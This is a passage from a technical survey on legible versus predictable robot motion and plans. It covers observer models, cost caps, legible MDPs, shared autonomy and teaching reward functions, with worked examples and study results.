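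A little experience may help. In another follow-up, 16 people first watched HERB reach directly for an object in a different place, and about 70 percent then said the direct path better matched their expectation. Dragan reports this as statistically significant, but if each person made one choice and chose at random, at least 11 of the 16 would choose the direct path about 11 percent of the time. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa found that familiarity did make a robot's motion significantly more predictable, but that the benefit depended on how natural the motion was.

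### When the two properties coincide

If there is only one plausible goal, an observer can infer it from ordinary, efficient motion, so the robot has no reason to exaggerate. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes predictable motion as maximising P(ξ | G\*), the probability of the path given the goal, and legible motion as maximising P(G\* | ξ), the probability of the goal given the path. The same path does both if it is efficient for the true goal and very unlikely for every other goal. In a corridor, for example, a robot driving straight towards one end cannot be heading for the other.

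Legibility and predictability also coincide when the goal is in the middle of a row. Suppose a third object stands at (0, 4) in the earlier example and is the robot's goal. If the robot's hand goes straight up to (0, 1), the observer gives the middle object a probability of 34.2 percent. If the hand moves to (0.5, 1) instead, this falls to 33.8 percent, and the probability of the right object rises to 38 percent. Bending away from one neighbour means bending towards the other, so the straight path is the most legible. It is still not very legible, because the observer is only 40 percent sure of the middle object even when the hand is three quarters of the way there.

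Legibility and predictability conflict most when the possible goals are close together. If the two objects in the original example were half as far apart, an observer watching a hand on the straight path would be only 51 percent confident of its goal at a height of 1, down from 54 percent. Reaching for something nearby is also more ambiguous. If the whole scene were half the size, the observer would be 52 percent confident a quarter of the way along, because changing course to the other object would add less distance. In both cases the robot has to bend its path more to make its goal equally clear.

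### What counts as the goal

Whether legible motion and predictable motion coincide also depends on what the observer wants to know. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor can see which end it is heading for, but may not know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues asked 45 people to walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide, placing stickers at each end, while a robot drove in the opposite direction. Each person encountered the robot running each of five control programs.

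One program made the robot's destination legible, which here amounted to driving predictably down the hallway. Another had no legibility term. The other three made the passing side legible, with the side either chosen at random or adapted to the person's movements. The researchers measured how long before the closest point of each encounter the robot and the person had settled on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart:

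| What the robot made legible | Seconds before the closest point | Competence rating, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| A passing side opposite the person's predicted side | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| The passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 | 5.75 |

Making the destination legible was no better than using no legibility term, which is consistent with the theory. The two adaptive programs received the highest ratings, but they also accommodated the side people seemed to prefer, so the ratings could reflect courtesy as much as clarity. Signalling a random side is a better test of signalling itself. It led to earlier agreement on how to pass but did not raise the competence rating.

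The timing measure is indirect, since the robot's steering alone can clear the path even if the person has not understood its intention. The researchers added this measure after they asked people directly how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, and the answers showed no significant differences between the programs. That question may also have measured the wrong thing, because it was about the robot's destination rather than the side on which it would pass.

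In a second study, another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The adaptive programs still produced agreement earlier, 1.78 and 2.35 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.81 seconds for the program with no legibility term. People's ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly. Goyal and colleagues' model represents distraction as a low β, so the same motion changes the person's beliefs less, but the study did not measure those beliefs.

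### How researchers use the distinction today

The 2013 definitions are still in use, and researchers have extended them from reaching to pointing, drone flight and multi-step plans. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) builds both properties into a robot policy learned from data. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) starts from the same distinction and compares expressive body motion with lights, text and sound as ways to communicate what a robot will do.

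Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, divide the intelligibility of a robot's behaviour into predictability and legibility. Their legibility score is the same weighted average as before. Their predictability score is the logarithm of the path's probability given the goal, divided by the number of steps.

Pagliarani and colleagues want a robot's motion to be both legible and predictable. For example, when an assistive arm carries a cup, its motion is not legible if a person cannot tell whether it will hand the cup over or put it down. If the arm makes its goal clear but then jerks or abruptly changes course, its motion is legible but not predictable. They recommend that a robot become more predictable as its uncertainty grows, and that it yield or ask for clarification if motion cannot make its intention clear.

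They also address the problem that HERB revealed. They propose estimating what people expect from the motions people demonstrate or approve, and from how often people step in to correct the robot, rather than assuming that everyone expects the shortest path. Their paper does not test this method, and they note that the estimates would depend on who took part and in what situation.

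## How far motion can be exaggerated, and for which observer

A robot that bends its path too little leaves its goal unclear, but bending it too far may also confuse people, because the path looks strange. The legibility score penalises only the first mistake, because it doesn't measure how strange the path looks.

### Climbing the legibility score

The program that Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) describe in *Generating Legible Motion* stores a path as a list of points. It starts with the most predictable path and repeats three steps:

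1. It calculates how shifting each point slightly in any direction would change the legibility score. Together these rates of change form the gradient.
2. It moves the points in the directions that raise the score, with a penalty on large moves.
3. It spreads each move over the neighbouring points so that the path stays smooth.

As a formula, this is

new path = old path + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇Legibility

where ∇Legibility is the gradient, η keeps the steps small and M⁻¹ does the smoothing. The bend comes early or late in the motion depending on which moments the score weights most.

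This method can get stuck on a path that no small change would improve, even if a very different path would score higher. It runs in real time when a simple formula gives the lowest cost of reaching each goal. With obstacles and many joints, the program has to approximate that cost.

### Why the score never stops rising

In the earlier example, a hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for the object at (1, 4) rather than the one at (−1, 4). Suppose the motion takes one unit of time, and its cost is half the squared speed, added up over that time. Halfway through, the hand is at height 2, but it can be any distance to the right. It moves in a straight line at a steady speed to that point, and then in another from there to the object.

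| Distance to the right at halfway | Cost of the path | Observer's belief in the right object at halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (straight path) | 8.5 | 88.1% |
| 1 | 9 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 13 | 99.97% |
| 3 | 21 | 99.999% |
| 5 | 49 | over 99.999% |

Moving the halfway point from 0.5 to 1 raises the belief by 10 percentage points and the cost by only 0.5. Moving it from 3 to 5 raises the belief by less than 0.001 percentage points and the cost by 28, but the program keeps moving the point because the score still rises.

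Dragan and Srinivasa prove that this happens for any two goals under this cost. At every point of the path, the gradient points from the wrong goal towards the right one. It shrinks as the path moves outwards but never reaches zero, so there is no most legible path.

Their remedy is a cap on the cost:

maximise Legibility(ξ), subject to C(ξ) ≤ cap

With a cap of 13, the hand in the example could go at most 2 to the right at halfway. Below the cap, the program climbs as before. Once the path reaches the cap, the program removes the part of each step that would raise the cost and corrects any small overshoot. Dragan and Srinivasa call the paths under the cap a trust region, because they trust their observer model only for those paths. They write the cap as β, which is unrelated to the rationality parameter.

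### Seven caps and 297 observers

To find out how high the cap should be, Dragan and Srinivasa used a dot moving towards one of two goals on a screen. They compared the most predictable path with the paths their program produced under caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people online and got 297 usable responses. Each person watched one path in a slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal. Responses were scored as in the experiment with 432 people.

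The size of the cap explained about 20 percent of the variation in scores. Every path with a cap of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the predictable one, and the average score was highest at a cap of 40. Scores did not fall significantly even at a cap of 320, though the researchers had expected them to fall beyond some point.

The scores may have hidden a problem in the middle of the motion. With a cap of 320, people tended either to guess very early or to wait until the dot arrived. The researchers therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of either the predictable path or a path with a cap of 40 or 320. The participants guessed the goal and rated both their confidence and how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal.

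Confidence and the share of correct guesses were both highest with the cap of 40. In the confidence analysis, which counted confident wrong answers against a path, the three paths differed significantly (p = 0.03). The paper also calls the difference between 40 and 320 significant but prints p = 0.45, probably a misprint, since the reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02 before correction for multiple comparisons. The clearest result was that people who saw the path with a cap of 320 believed much more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001).

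The best cap for a scene with one dot and two goals may not suit other scenes. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the cap from the user or setting it according to how ambiguous the predictable path is. They also suspect that a human arm would need a lower cap than a robot.

### An observer who can suspect something else

The observer model cannot represent the possibility that the dot is heading for neither goal. Its probabilities for the listed goals always add up to one, so it compares only how inefficient a path is for each goal. If a path is very inefficient for the right-hand object and far more inefficient for the left-hand one, the model assigns the right-hand object a probability close to one.

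Suppose the observer in the reaching example also considers a third possibility, "something else", under which any motion is as likely as a detour costing 3 would be under a listed goal. The beliefs at halfway become:

| Distance to the right at halfway | Right object, two goals only | Right object, with the third option | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 84.4% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 90.9% | 7.5% |
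| 2 | 99.97% | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 99.999% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A moderate bend still helps this observer, but a large one makes the observer rule out both objects. A program using this model would not need a cap to keep it from exaggerating too far, but it would still need data from people to estimate how readily they suspect a different goal. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that their cap keeps the program away from paths where the model fails but does not fix the model.

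### When a straight reach is just as clear

Other experiments suggest that a robot may not need to bend its path at all. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people near a real two-armed robot and a row of 15 cups, ten of them targets. Each person watched 150 eight-second reaches and kept a pointer aimed at the cup they thought the robot would take.

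People settled on the right cup soonest when the robot's hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup. A curved path with the hand pointing at the cup came second. The path that required the least joint movement was generally the hardest to read, especially early in the motion.

The difference between the straight and curved paths was never statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that straight paths are better. People did take significantly longer to settle on the right cup when the hand followed the same straight line but pointed downwards. Zhao and colleagues suggest that curves may confuse people when there are many targets, as the earlier example with three objects in a row would predict. They also designed their curves manually and did not optimise the legibility score.

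Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* that arm design and the measure of success also matter. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) review this work in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* and report that simple or straight motion can be as clear as curved motion, depending on how human-like the robot is.

Kebüde and colleagues also studied how people signal with their own hands. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles 5 centimetres apart while the experimenter opposite either worked on a laptop or watched. When the experimenter watched, participants had to make their choice clear through movement alone. They took 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and their hands were fully open after 59 percent of the motion instead of 71. Many also changed their grip, for example by grasping the further bottle from above. Few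 noticeably exaggerated their path, but the video could not have shown a deviation of a centimetre or two.

The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm and asked 30 people to guess its target in 96 videos. The score was the share of the video that a person watched before guessing correctly, or 1 if the guess was wrong, so lower scores are better:

| Cues in the robot's motion | Average score |
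|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.63 |
| Exaggerated path and changed grip | 0.49 |
| Slower motion and changed grip | 0.46 |
| All four cues | 0.44 |

Exaggeration alone made people's guesses significantly worse, but combining all four cues gave the best score. The bend may have been hard to read because the videos had a single camera angle with poor depth and the robot always exaggerated sideways. The benefit of slower motion may be partly an artefact, because a viewer's reaction time takes up a smaller share of a longer video.

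### Where the observer stands

The same movement looks different from different places. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) tested this in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, as part of a comparison between ten legibility formulas and people's guesses. Researchers usually test a formula by generating its best path and comparing it with one other path, but comparing ten formulas in pairs would take 45 experiments. Wallkötter and colleagues instead collected guesses about a fixed set of paths and checked how closely each formula's scores matched them.

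In the main test, 640 people watched a real robot arm reach for one of three objects. Each person saw one of eight paths, stopped at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the way. Correlations between the formulas' scores and people's guesses were mostly around 0.5 in size. Some of that correlation may arise only because goals become clearer as the hand gets closer. The reward-based formulas correlated negatively with the guesses because they penalised long paths so heavily that the later, clearer stages scored worse.

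The method with the highest correlation asks people for guesses and includes those guesses in its score, so it cannot replace asking people. Among the formulas that need no human input, the researchers recommend one based on the angle between the hand's direction of movement and the direction of the goal.

In a second test, 102 people watched the first half of two simulated reaches from one of three angles. The angle affected how often they guessed correctly, but most formulas gave the same score for every angle. One exception applies Dragan and Srinivasa's formula to the path as the observer sees it. Their original formula rated the straighter path as more legible, but people found the other path clearer. Two paths are too few to judge a formula by, however.

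A robot serving a room has to consider what each observer can see. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni plan paths for robot waiters so that the informative movements fall within a particular observer's field of view.

Clutter also makes it harder to tell which object a robot is reaching for. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues had 40 people watch real robots reach for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 scattered objects. People's first guesses were significantly worse in the cluttered scene for both planning programs tested.

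With five objects, a program that planned paths using an attraction to the target and a repulsion from everything else did about as well as an established legible planner. It did significantly better than that planner in clutter. In the cluttered scene it multiplied the repulsion by only 0.06, so its hand moved towards the target more directly than it would have at full repulsion.

### Learning the observer from guesses

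If hand-written formulas predict people's guesses poorly, a program could instead learn an observer model from those guesses. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposes a neural network that rates how strongly each hand position suggests a given goal. The program adds up these ratings along the path and converts the totals into a probability for each goal. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities match how often people chose each goal. Because the network rates each goal separately, it can handle a new scene with a different number of objects.

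So far, the researchers have trained this network on 100,000 simulated paths in 250 scenes, using goal probabilities calculated by four existing formulas rather than guesses from people. In scenes with new arrangements or numbers of objects, it matched those formulas with an accuracy of 88 to 100 percent, compared with 75 to 88 percent for an adapted inverse reinforcement learning method. These results show that the network can imitate the formulas, including their mistakes, but not that it can predict what people would guess.

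The network needed about 10,000 paths to reach 80 percent accuracy. About 80 people judged each path in the comparison of ten formulas, so 10,000 paths would require about 800,000 judgements at that rate. Fewer judgements per path might be enough, but Wallkötter and colleagues consider even 10,000 paths too many for people to label.

Some problems would remain even with human data. The network's probabilities still add up to one across the objects in the scene, so it cannot represent the suspicion that the robot is doing something else. It also receives only the hand's position, so it cannot learn from where the hand is pointing.

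### Generators with adjustable expressiveness

Some recent programs learn to generate legible paths directly. They use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into something like their training examples through a series of small corrections.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, by Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), describes a program that lets a user choose how legible a path should be, from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the most legible. To make the training data, the researchers generated curves by computer that bend in many ways, used a formula to score how quickly each curve approached its own goal rather than the others, and ranked the curves by score. One diffusion model learned to draw a path for any chosen rank, and another learned to turn the path into robot actions.

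In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, the formula's scores changed smoothly with the setting. At the most legible setting, the program roughly matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier program that always aims for the clearest path. No people judged the results. A setting of 0 corresponds to the middle rank in the training data, which may not be the path people expect, although Shi and colleagues describe it as the most predictable.

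The user of that program has to decide how much legibility a scene needs. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) automates this choice with a program that draws an ellipse around the robot's hand, extending past the hand's target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the program treats the scene as ambiguous and exaggerates the motion. Otherwise, the robot takes an efficient path.

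Its base model learned from 200 simulated curves for each task, some nearly straight and others strongly bent. The researchers then left that model unchanged and trained two small networks to steer it, one with the most legible fifth of the curves and the other with the most efficient fifth. They measured how far the path stayed from the wrong object, especially early on, and how short it was. On both measures, 0 and 1 correspond to the lowest and highest values in the training data. The results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two objects were:

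| Program | Separation, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Separation, clear scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Program that adapts to the scene | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The adaptive program was somewhat less efficient than the base model in ambiguous scenes and more efficient in clear ones. Legibility Diffuser stayed away from the wrong object in both kinds of scene, but this made it much less efficient. The separation measure has the same flaw as the original legibility score, because it keeps rising as the hand moves further from the wrong object.

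The adaptive program is unlikely to exaggerate motion more than the curves it learned from, which the researchers chose without testing how people read them. They also ran the program on a real robot arm but did not ask anyone to guess what the arm was reaching for.

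## Legibility in plans and multi-step decisions

The order of someone's actions can also reveal their goal. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) gives the example of two partners assembling a cabinet. If one collects every piece of the frame before joining any, the other can see that the drawers are free to work on. To plan such behaviour, an agent has to score its choices in an MDP rather than the shape of a path, and allow for actions that sometimes fail.

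### Two ways to reward clarity

Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, define a legible MDP, in which each state combines the state of the world with the observer's current belief b. The observer expects noisy-rational choice. After action a leads from s to s′, the observer's new belief in each possible goal G is

b′(G) ∝ P(s′ | s, a, G) × P(a | s, G) × b(G)

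The first factor matters only if actions work differently under different goals. The agent's reward is the negative of the distance between b′ and b\*, the belief that gives the true goal a probability of one:

legible reward = −‖b′ − b\*‖

The belief has to be part of the state because the best signal depends on what the observer already thinks.

The task's own reward does not appear in this formula, so the most legible policy can be arbitrarily bad at the task. In one example, a driver accelerates towards a junction to show an oncoming car that they will not give way. If the driver cares only about legibility, they may not stop even when the car ahead slows down. Miura and Zilberstein therefore allow only actions that lose at most δ compared with the best available one:

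V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ≤ δ

V\* and Q\* are the values under the best policy for the task. The limit applies to each step, so losses can still add up. With δ = 1, an agent could lose 20 points over 20 steps.

The policy-legible MDP, which Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022) introduced in *Guess what I'm doing*, leaves the observer's belief out of the state. It replaces the task reward with a score for how well each action singles out the true goal G\*. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, this is

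score(s, a) = P(a | s, G\*) / Σ P(a | s, G), summing over all possible goals G

The score treats every action as if it were the first one the observer had seen.

### A grid with two goals

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom middle cell of a 3-by-3 grid. Its goal is the top left cell, but the observer thinks the top right cell is equally likely. Each step costs 1 point, including a wasted step into a wall, β is 1 and there is no discounting. Three routes reach the goal in three steps:

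| Route | Observer's belief after each step | Total legible reward | Policy-legible score of each step | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up, up | 88%, 92%, 94% | −0.37 | 0.88, 0.59, 0.60 | 2.08 |
| Up, left, up | 50%, 88%, 92% | −0.99 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.60 | 1.99 |
| Up, up, left | 50%, 50%, 88% | −1.58 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.88 | 1.88 |

Both methods choose to go left first. All three routes are equally short, so going left adds no distance, and the agent would make the same choice with δ = 0.

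The methods differ after the first step. The observer in the legible MDP remembers that the agent went left, and becomes more confident as the agent goes up. The policy-legible score for going up is only 0.59, because an agent heading for the top right might also go up from there. Pushing against the left wall would score 0.59 too. An agent rewarded only with the sum of these scores could push against the wall forever, so the designer has to make reaching the goal worth more than delaying.

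In return, the policy-legible method needs much less computation. It solves one ordinary MDP for each goal and one more for the score, all with the grid's nine cells as states. The legible MDP also requires solving an MDP for each goal, but it then requires planning over combinations of cells and beliefs. Different histories can lead to different beliefs, and with four possible moves there are over a million histories of ten steps.

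*Guess what I'm doing* (2022) reports advantages over earlier methods in simulated tasks of varying complexity. Faria and colleagues later summarised the result as faster solutions at the same level of legibility. The paper also uses legible policies as demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning.

Other researchers change when or how the agent trades reward for clarity. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) calls a policy legible if an observer can tell it apart from a set of other policies. The agent departs from its usual action mainly in states where the other policies would probably take that action too. In *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues propose learning the legibility function and its balance with the task reward instead of setting them by hand.

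### Legible, explicable, predictable and transparent

Researchers who study planning use several similar terms, and not always consistently. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, tried to sort them out:

| Term | What the observer already knows | What the behaviour does |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | A list of possible goals | Leaves fewer goals possible |
| Explicable | The goal | Comes close to a plan the observer expects |
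| Predictable | The goal and the actions so far | Leaves few ways to continue |
| Transparent | A list of possible goals | The same as legible |

The word "predictable" causes the most confusion. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, which is closer to "explicable" in this table. Chakraborti and colleagues use "predictable" for behaviour whose next steps are easy to guess, even if the plan as a whole is odd. Some authors use "transparent" more broadly, for any system whose workings or beliefs people can understand.

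The route "up, up, left" in the 3-by-3 grid shows that a route can have some of these properties and lack others. It is explicable, because it is one of the shortest routes to the goal. After two steps up, it is also predictable in the planners' sense, because an observer who knows the goal can be sure that the shortest way to finish is to go left. But an observer who doesn't know the goal still gives each corner a probability of 50 percent, so the route is not legible. An explicable route may not be predictable at the start, because any of the three shortest routes would fit what the observer expects.

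A plan can also have a clear goal without being explicable. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down. To them, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step even if the destination is obvious. The robot can't safely skip the step, but it can explain that driving requires a tucked arm, which makes the plan the best one in the person's model as well.

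Sreedharan and colleagues also show how a single Bayesian observer can account for both explicability and legibility. This observer includes the hypothesis that none of its other explanations fits the robot's behaviour, similar to the "something else" option in the earlier reaching example. An explicable plan keeps the probability of that hypothesis low. The usual definition of legibility sets its prior probability to zero, so a plan can score well on legibility while making people doubt that they understand the robot at all.

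### Observers who miss part of the action

So far, the observer has seen every action. Sreedharan and colleagues also consider observers whose sensors cannot tell some actions apart. Such an observer keeps a list of every state that fits the signals received. A plan is j-legible if it reaches the true goal and the signals it produces leave at most j goals possible, including the true one.

In their example, a supervisor monitors a port through sensors that report when a crate goes onto a ship and when new cargo arrives, but not which crates they are. Suppose the port starts with only a red crate, and the robot has to load it and take delivery of a blue and a green crate. If the robot loads first, the supervisor knows that the red crate is on the ship, so the plan is 1-legible. If it takes the delivery first, the loaded crate could be any of the three, so the plan is 3-legible. Both plans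 consist of the same actions, and neither takes more work.

The algorithm finds a j-legible plan by searching over the robot's actual state together with the list of states that the observer considers possible. It prioritizes steps that bring the true goal closer and make at least n − j of the n goals harder to reach in that list. It accepts a plan only if the final list is consistent with at most j goals.

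This definition counts the goals that remain possible and ignores how probable each one is, so a barely possible goal counts as much as an almost certain one. It also applies to an observer who receives all the signals after the plan is finished, so a plan that reveals the goal early scores no better than one that reveals it late.

A related problem arises when the observer knows the goal but not the plan. In a rescue example, the observer can count a robot's steps but not see exactly where it is. The robot chooses a medical kit that it can reach by only two short paths, because a more distant kit would leave the observer many more possible paths to consider.

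*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) uses probabilities instead of counts, in mazes where the observer sees only some cells or sees them unreliably. Not seeing the agent can then be informative. If the agent disappears from one visible cell and does not appear in the next visible one, the observer can infer that it turned off before reaching it, and may then assign the true goal a higher probability.

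In the experiments, once the observer strongly believed in the right goal, further progress barely changed the legibility reward, and the planning program had trouble finding policies that reliably reached the goal. So the researchers combined the legibility reward with a reward from the observer's model of the task. They didn't need a second reward for explicability.

### How much longer legible plans are

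In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) measured the trade-offs of making plans legible. They used an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans for a goal, then chose among them.

For each goal, their model observer compares the shortest plan with the shortest plan that includes the actions seen so far. If these have 10 and 12 actions, the goal gets a rationality score of 10/12, or 0.83. The observer assigns exponentially higher probabilities to goals with higher scores. The method averages the resulting legibility over the steps of a plan, subtracts a penalty for length, and picks the plan with the highest total.

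The tests covered nine kinds of planning problem, with ten problems of each kind and four possible goals per problem. The table compares the chosen plans with the shortest ones for six of the nine kinds, when the observer saw every action. A value of 2 means twice as legible or twice as long:

| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, penalty of 0.01 per action | Length, penalty of 0.01 per action |
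|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

How much longer a plan must be to become more legible depends heavily on the task. In the kitchen, plans that were 26 percent longer were 43 percent more legible, while in the grid a 35 percent increase in length barely improved legibility. In logistics and block stacking, repeating a loop of actions could keep raising the legibility score, just as bending an arm's path further and further does. A penalty of 0.1 per action removed nearly all the extra length, but also nearly all the gain in legibility.

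Hiding some of the actions from the observer reduced the gain in legibility in logistics, from 3.08 to 1.15 when the observer missed 80 percent of the information. In intrusion detection, it raised the gain from zero to 1.16. Persiani and Hellström conclude that it is hard to predict how much legibility can be improved in a new task. They scored legibility with the same kind of observer model that they used to choose the plans, and no people judged the results.

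They also argue that a robot should calculate legibility using the observer's understanding of the task. In their example, a commander watches a rescue robot on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot chooses a route that is legible on that map, even though it crosses rough ground that only the robot can detect. A legible route can therefore be harder for the robot to travel than the observer realises.

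### When a clearer leader helps a team

A longer plan can still save time if it stops a teammate from heading the wrong way. Faria and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated pairs of agents. The leader knew the order in which the pair had to complete a series of goals, and followed either an optimal policy or a policy-legible one. The follower always used Bayesian inference to infer the next goal from the leader's movements.

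In the first task, the pair had to collect six items of food, and both agents had to be present to pick up each one. The researchers ran 250 simulations with each leader on each of seven grid sizes. Pairs with a legible leader finished significantly sooner on five of the seven sizes. The exceptions were the 5-by-5 grid, where the averages were 38 and 39 steps, and the 8-by-8 grid, where they were 54 and 55.

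The follower also usually recognised the next item sooner. The improvement was half a step to one step per item on grids up to 8-by-8, and about 8 to 17 steps on larger ones. A clear signal helps more on a large grid because a follower who guesses wrong there can waste many steps. The paper calls the improvement significant for every grid size, but the reported p-value for the 5-by-5 grid is 0.08.

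The second task was to surround seven prey that moved away from the hunters. On a 10-by-10 grid, the legible leader cut the average time from about 113 steps to 90. On larger grids, teams with legible and optimal leaders took about the same time, roughly 135 steps on a 15-by-15 grid and 315 on a 20-by-20 grid. Followers of the legible leader still recognised the target sooner on the 15-by-15 grid, but the team lost the time this saved elsewhere in the hunt. Faria and colleagues suggest that on large grids an optimal leader's direct pursuit gives the prey less chance to cluster together. They propose signalling while the prey are spread out and switching to direct pursuit when clusters form.

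Results from the two tasks suggest that legibility helps a team when a teammate can't finish without knowing the goal and the goal doesn't move. It helps less when signalling gives opponents time to respond. The followers were programs that interpreted every movement as a clue, so human teammates might gain less.

### Showing users what a robot thinks they want

In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot, which has no goal of its own, infers what they want and helps them reach it. If a tissue and a cup are in almost the same direction, a direct movement doesn't show the user which one the robot has inferred. The user may keep steering when they could let go, or notice a mistake too late.

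Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have the robot reveal its belief through its movements. For the goal θ\* that it considers most likely, it scores each possible action by

L(a) = log P(a | s, θ\*) − log max P(a | s, θ), taking the maximum over all other goals θ

The score L(a) compares how likely a user would be to take action a if they wanted each object. An action three times as likely for someone who wants the tissue as for someone who wants the cup scores log 3, or about 1.1, and an action equally likely for both scores 0. The robot chooses the action that maximises λL(a) minus the remaining distance to the goal, where λ is the weight given to clarity. Because the robot scores one action at a time, it can respond immediately when the user changes direction.

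The user's input normally makes up 60 percent of the combined movement. This share can fall to 20 percent as the robot gets closer to the object and its confidence rises above 60 percent. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

Twenty people tried a simulated version with two objects close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked which object the robot thought they wanted:

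| Weight on clarity, λ | Identified the robot's belief | Thought the robot understood them | Rating of collaboration, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 38% | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 6.95 |

When clarity had no weight, people did little better than chance at identifying the robot's belief. Raising the weight from 5 to 10 barely changed their answers, and some participants found the robot too assertive at 10.

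Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible assistance, their average joystick input during a trial fell by 27 percent, while the time per trial rose by 12 percent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Because the trials were longer, total input fell by less, about 18 percent. Participants also found the robot's behaviour more intuitive, with ratings rising from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10.

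The study did not directly test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong object. Clear movement should help the user notice the mistake sooner. But Liu and colleagues warn that the error may be harder to ignore, because the robot takes more control as its confidence grows.

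## Machines that teach people their own reward function

Legible behaviour shows people what a machine is trying to do now, but not how it will act in a situation they haven't seen. To predict that, they need a sense of its reward function. The machine can teach them its reward function by demonstration, as a person can teach a robot.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a right turn. The car suddenly brakes and merges behind another car. A passenger who knew that the car valued safety far more than speed would have expected this, but one who didn't might be frightened.

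A legible robot changes its behaviour to make its goal clear. The car in this example instead always takes the best path for its own reward, and a teaching program chooses the situations in which people watch it. On an empty road, cautious and aggressive cars both drive at the speed limit and stay in their lane, so people learn nothing about how the car weighs safety against speed. When the car needs to join a lane with another car in it, an aggressive car speeds up and cuts in front, while a cautious one slows down and merges behind.

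The program looks for the situations that maximise

P(w\* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

where w\* is the car's true feature weights and ξ₁ to ξₙ are its best paths in those situations. This assumes that people already know which features matter, such as speed and distance from other cars, and that the car really acts on the weights it teaches.

### Learners who cannot measure every difference

An exact learner rules out every reward under which some other path would have been even slightly better. In Huang and colleagues' driving task, a single example was enough to teach such a learner, because every other candidate reward would have produced a slightly different path in that situation. People can't judge paths that precisely. The researchers therefore modelled learners who compare the path they see with the best path for each candidate reward w, and allow for some difference d between the two. The learner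 can update in one of two ways:

All-or-nothing: P(ξ | w) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

Gradual: P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(−λd)

Here τ is the largest difference the learner overlooks, and λ sets how quickly belief in a reward falls as the difference grows. There are three ways to measure d:

- **Reward:** how much less the observed path would earn under w than the best path for w.
- **Position:** how far apart the two paths are on average.
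- **Strategy:** zero if both paths follow the same strategy, such as merging in front, and infinite if they don't.

The gradual update with the reward measure is the same as the noisy-rational rule, up to a normalising factor, with λ as the rationality parameter β. The strategy measure gives the same result with either update, so the six combinations of update and measure produce five different models.

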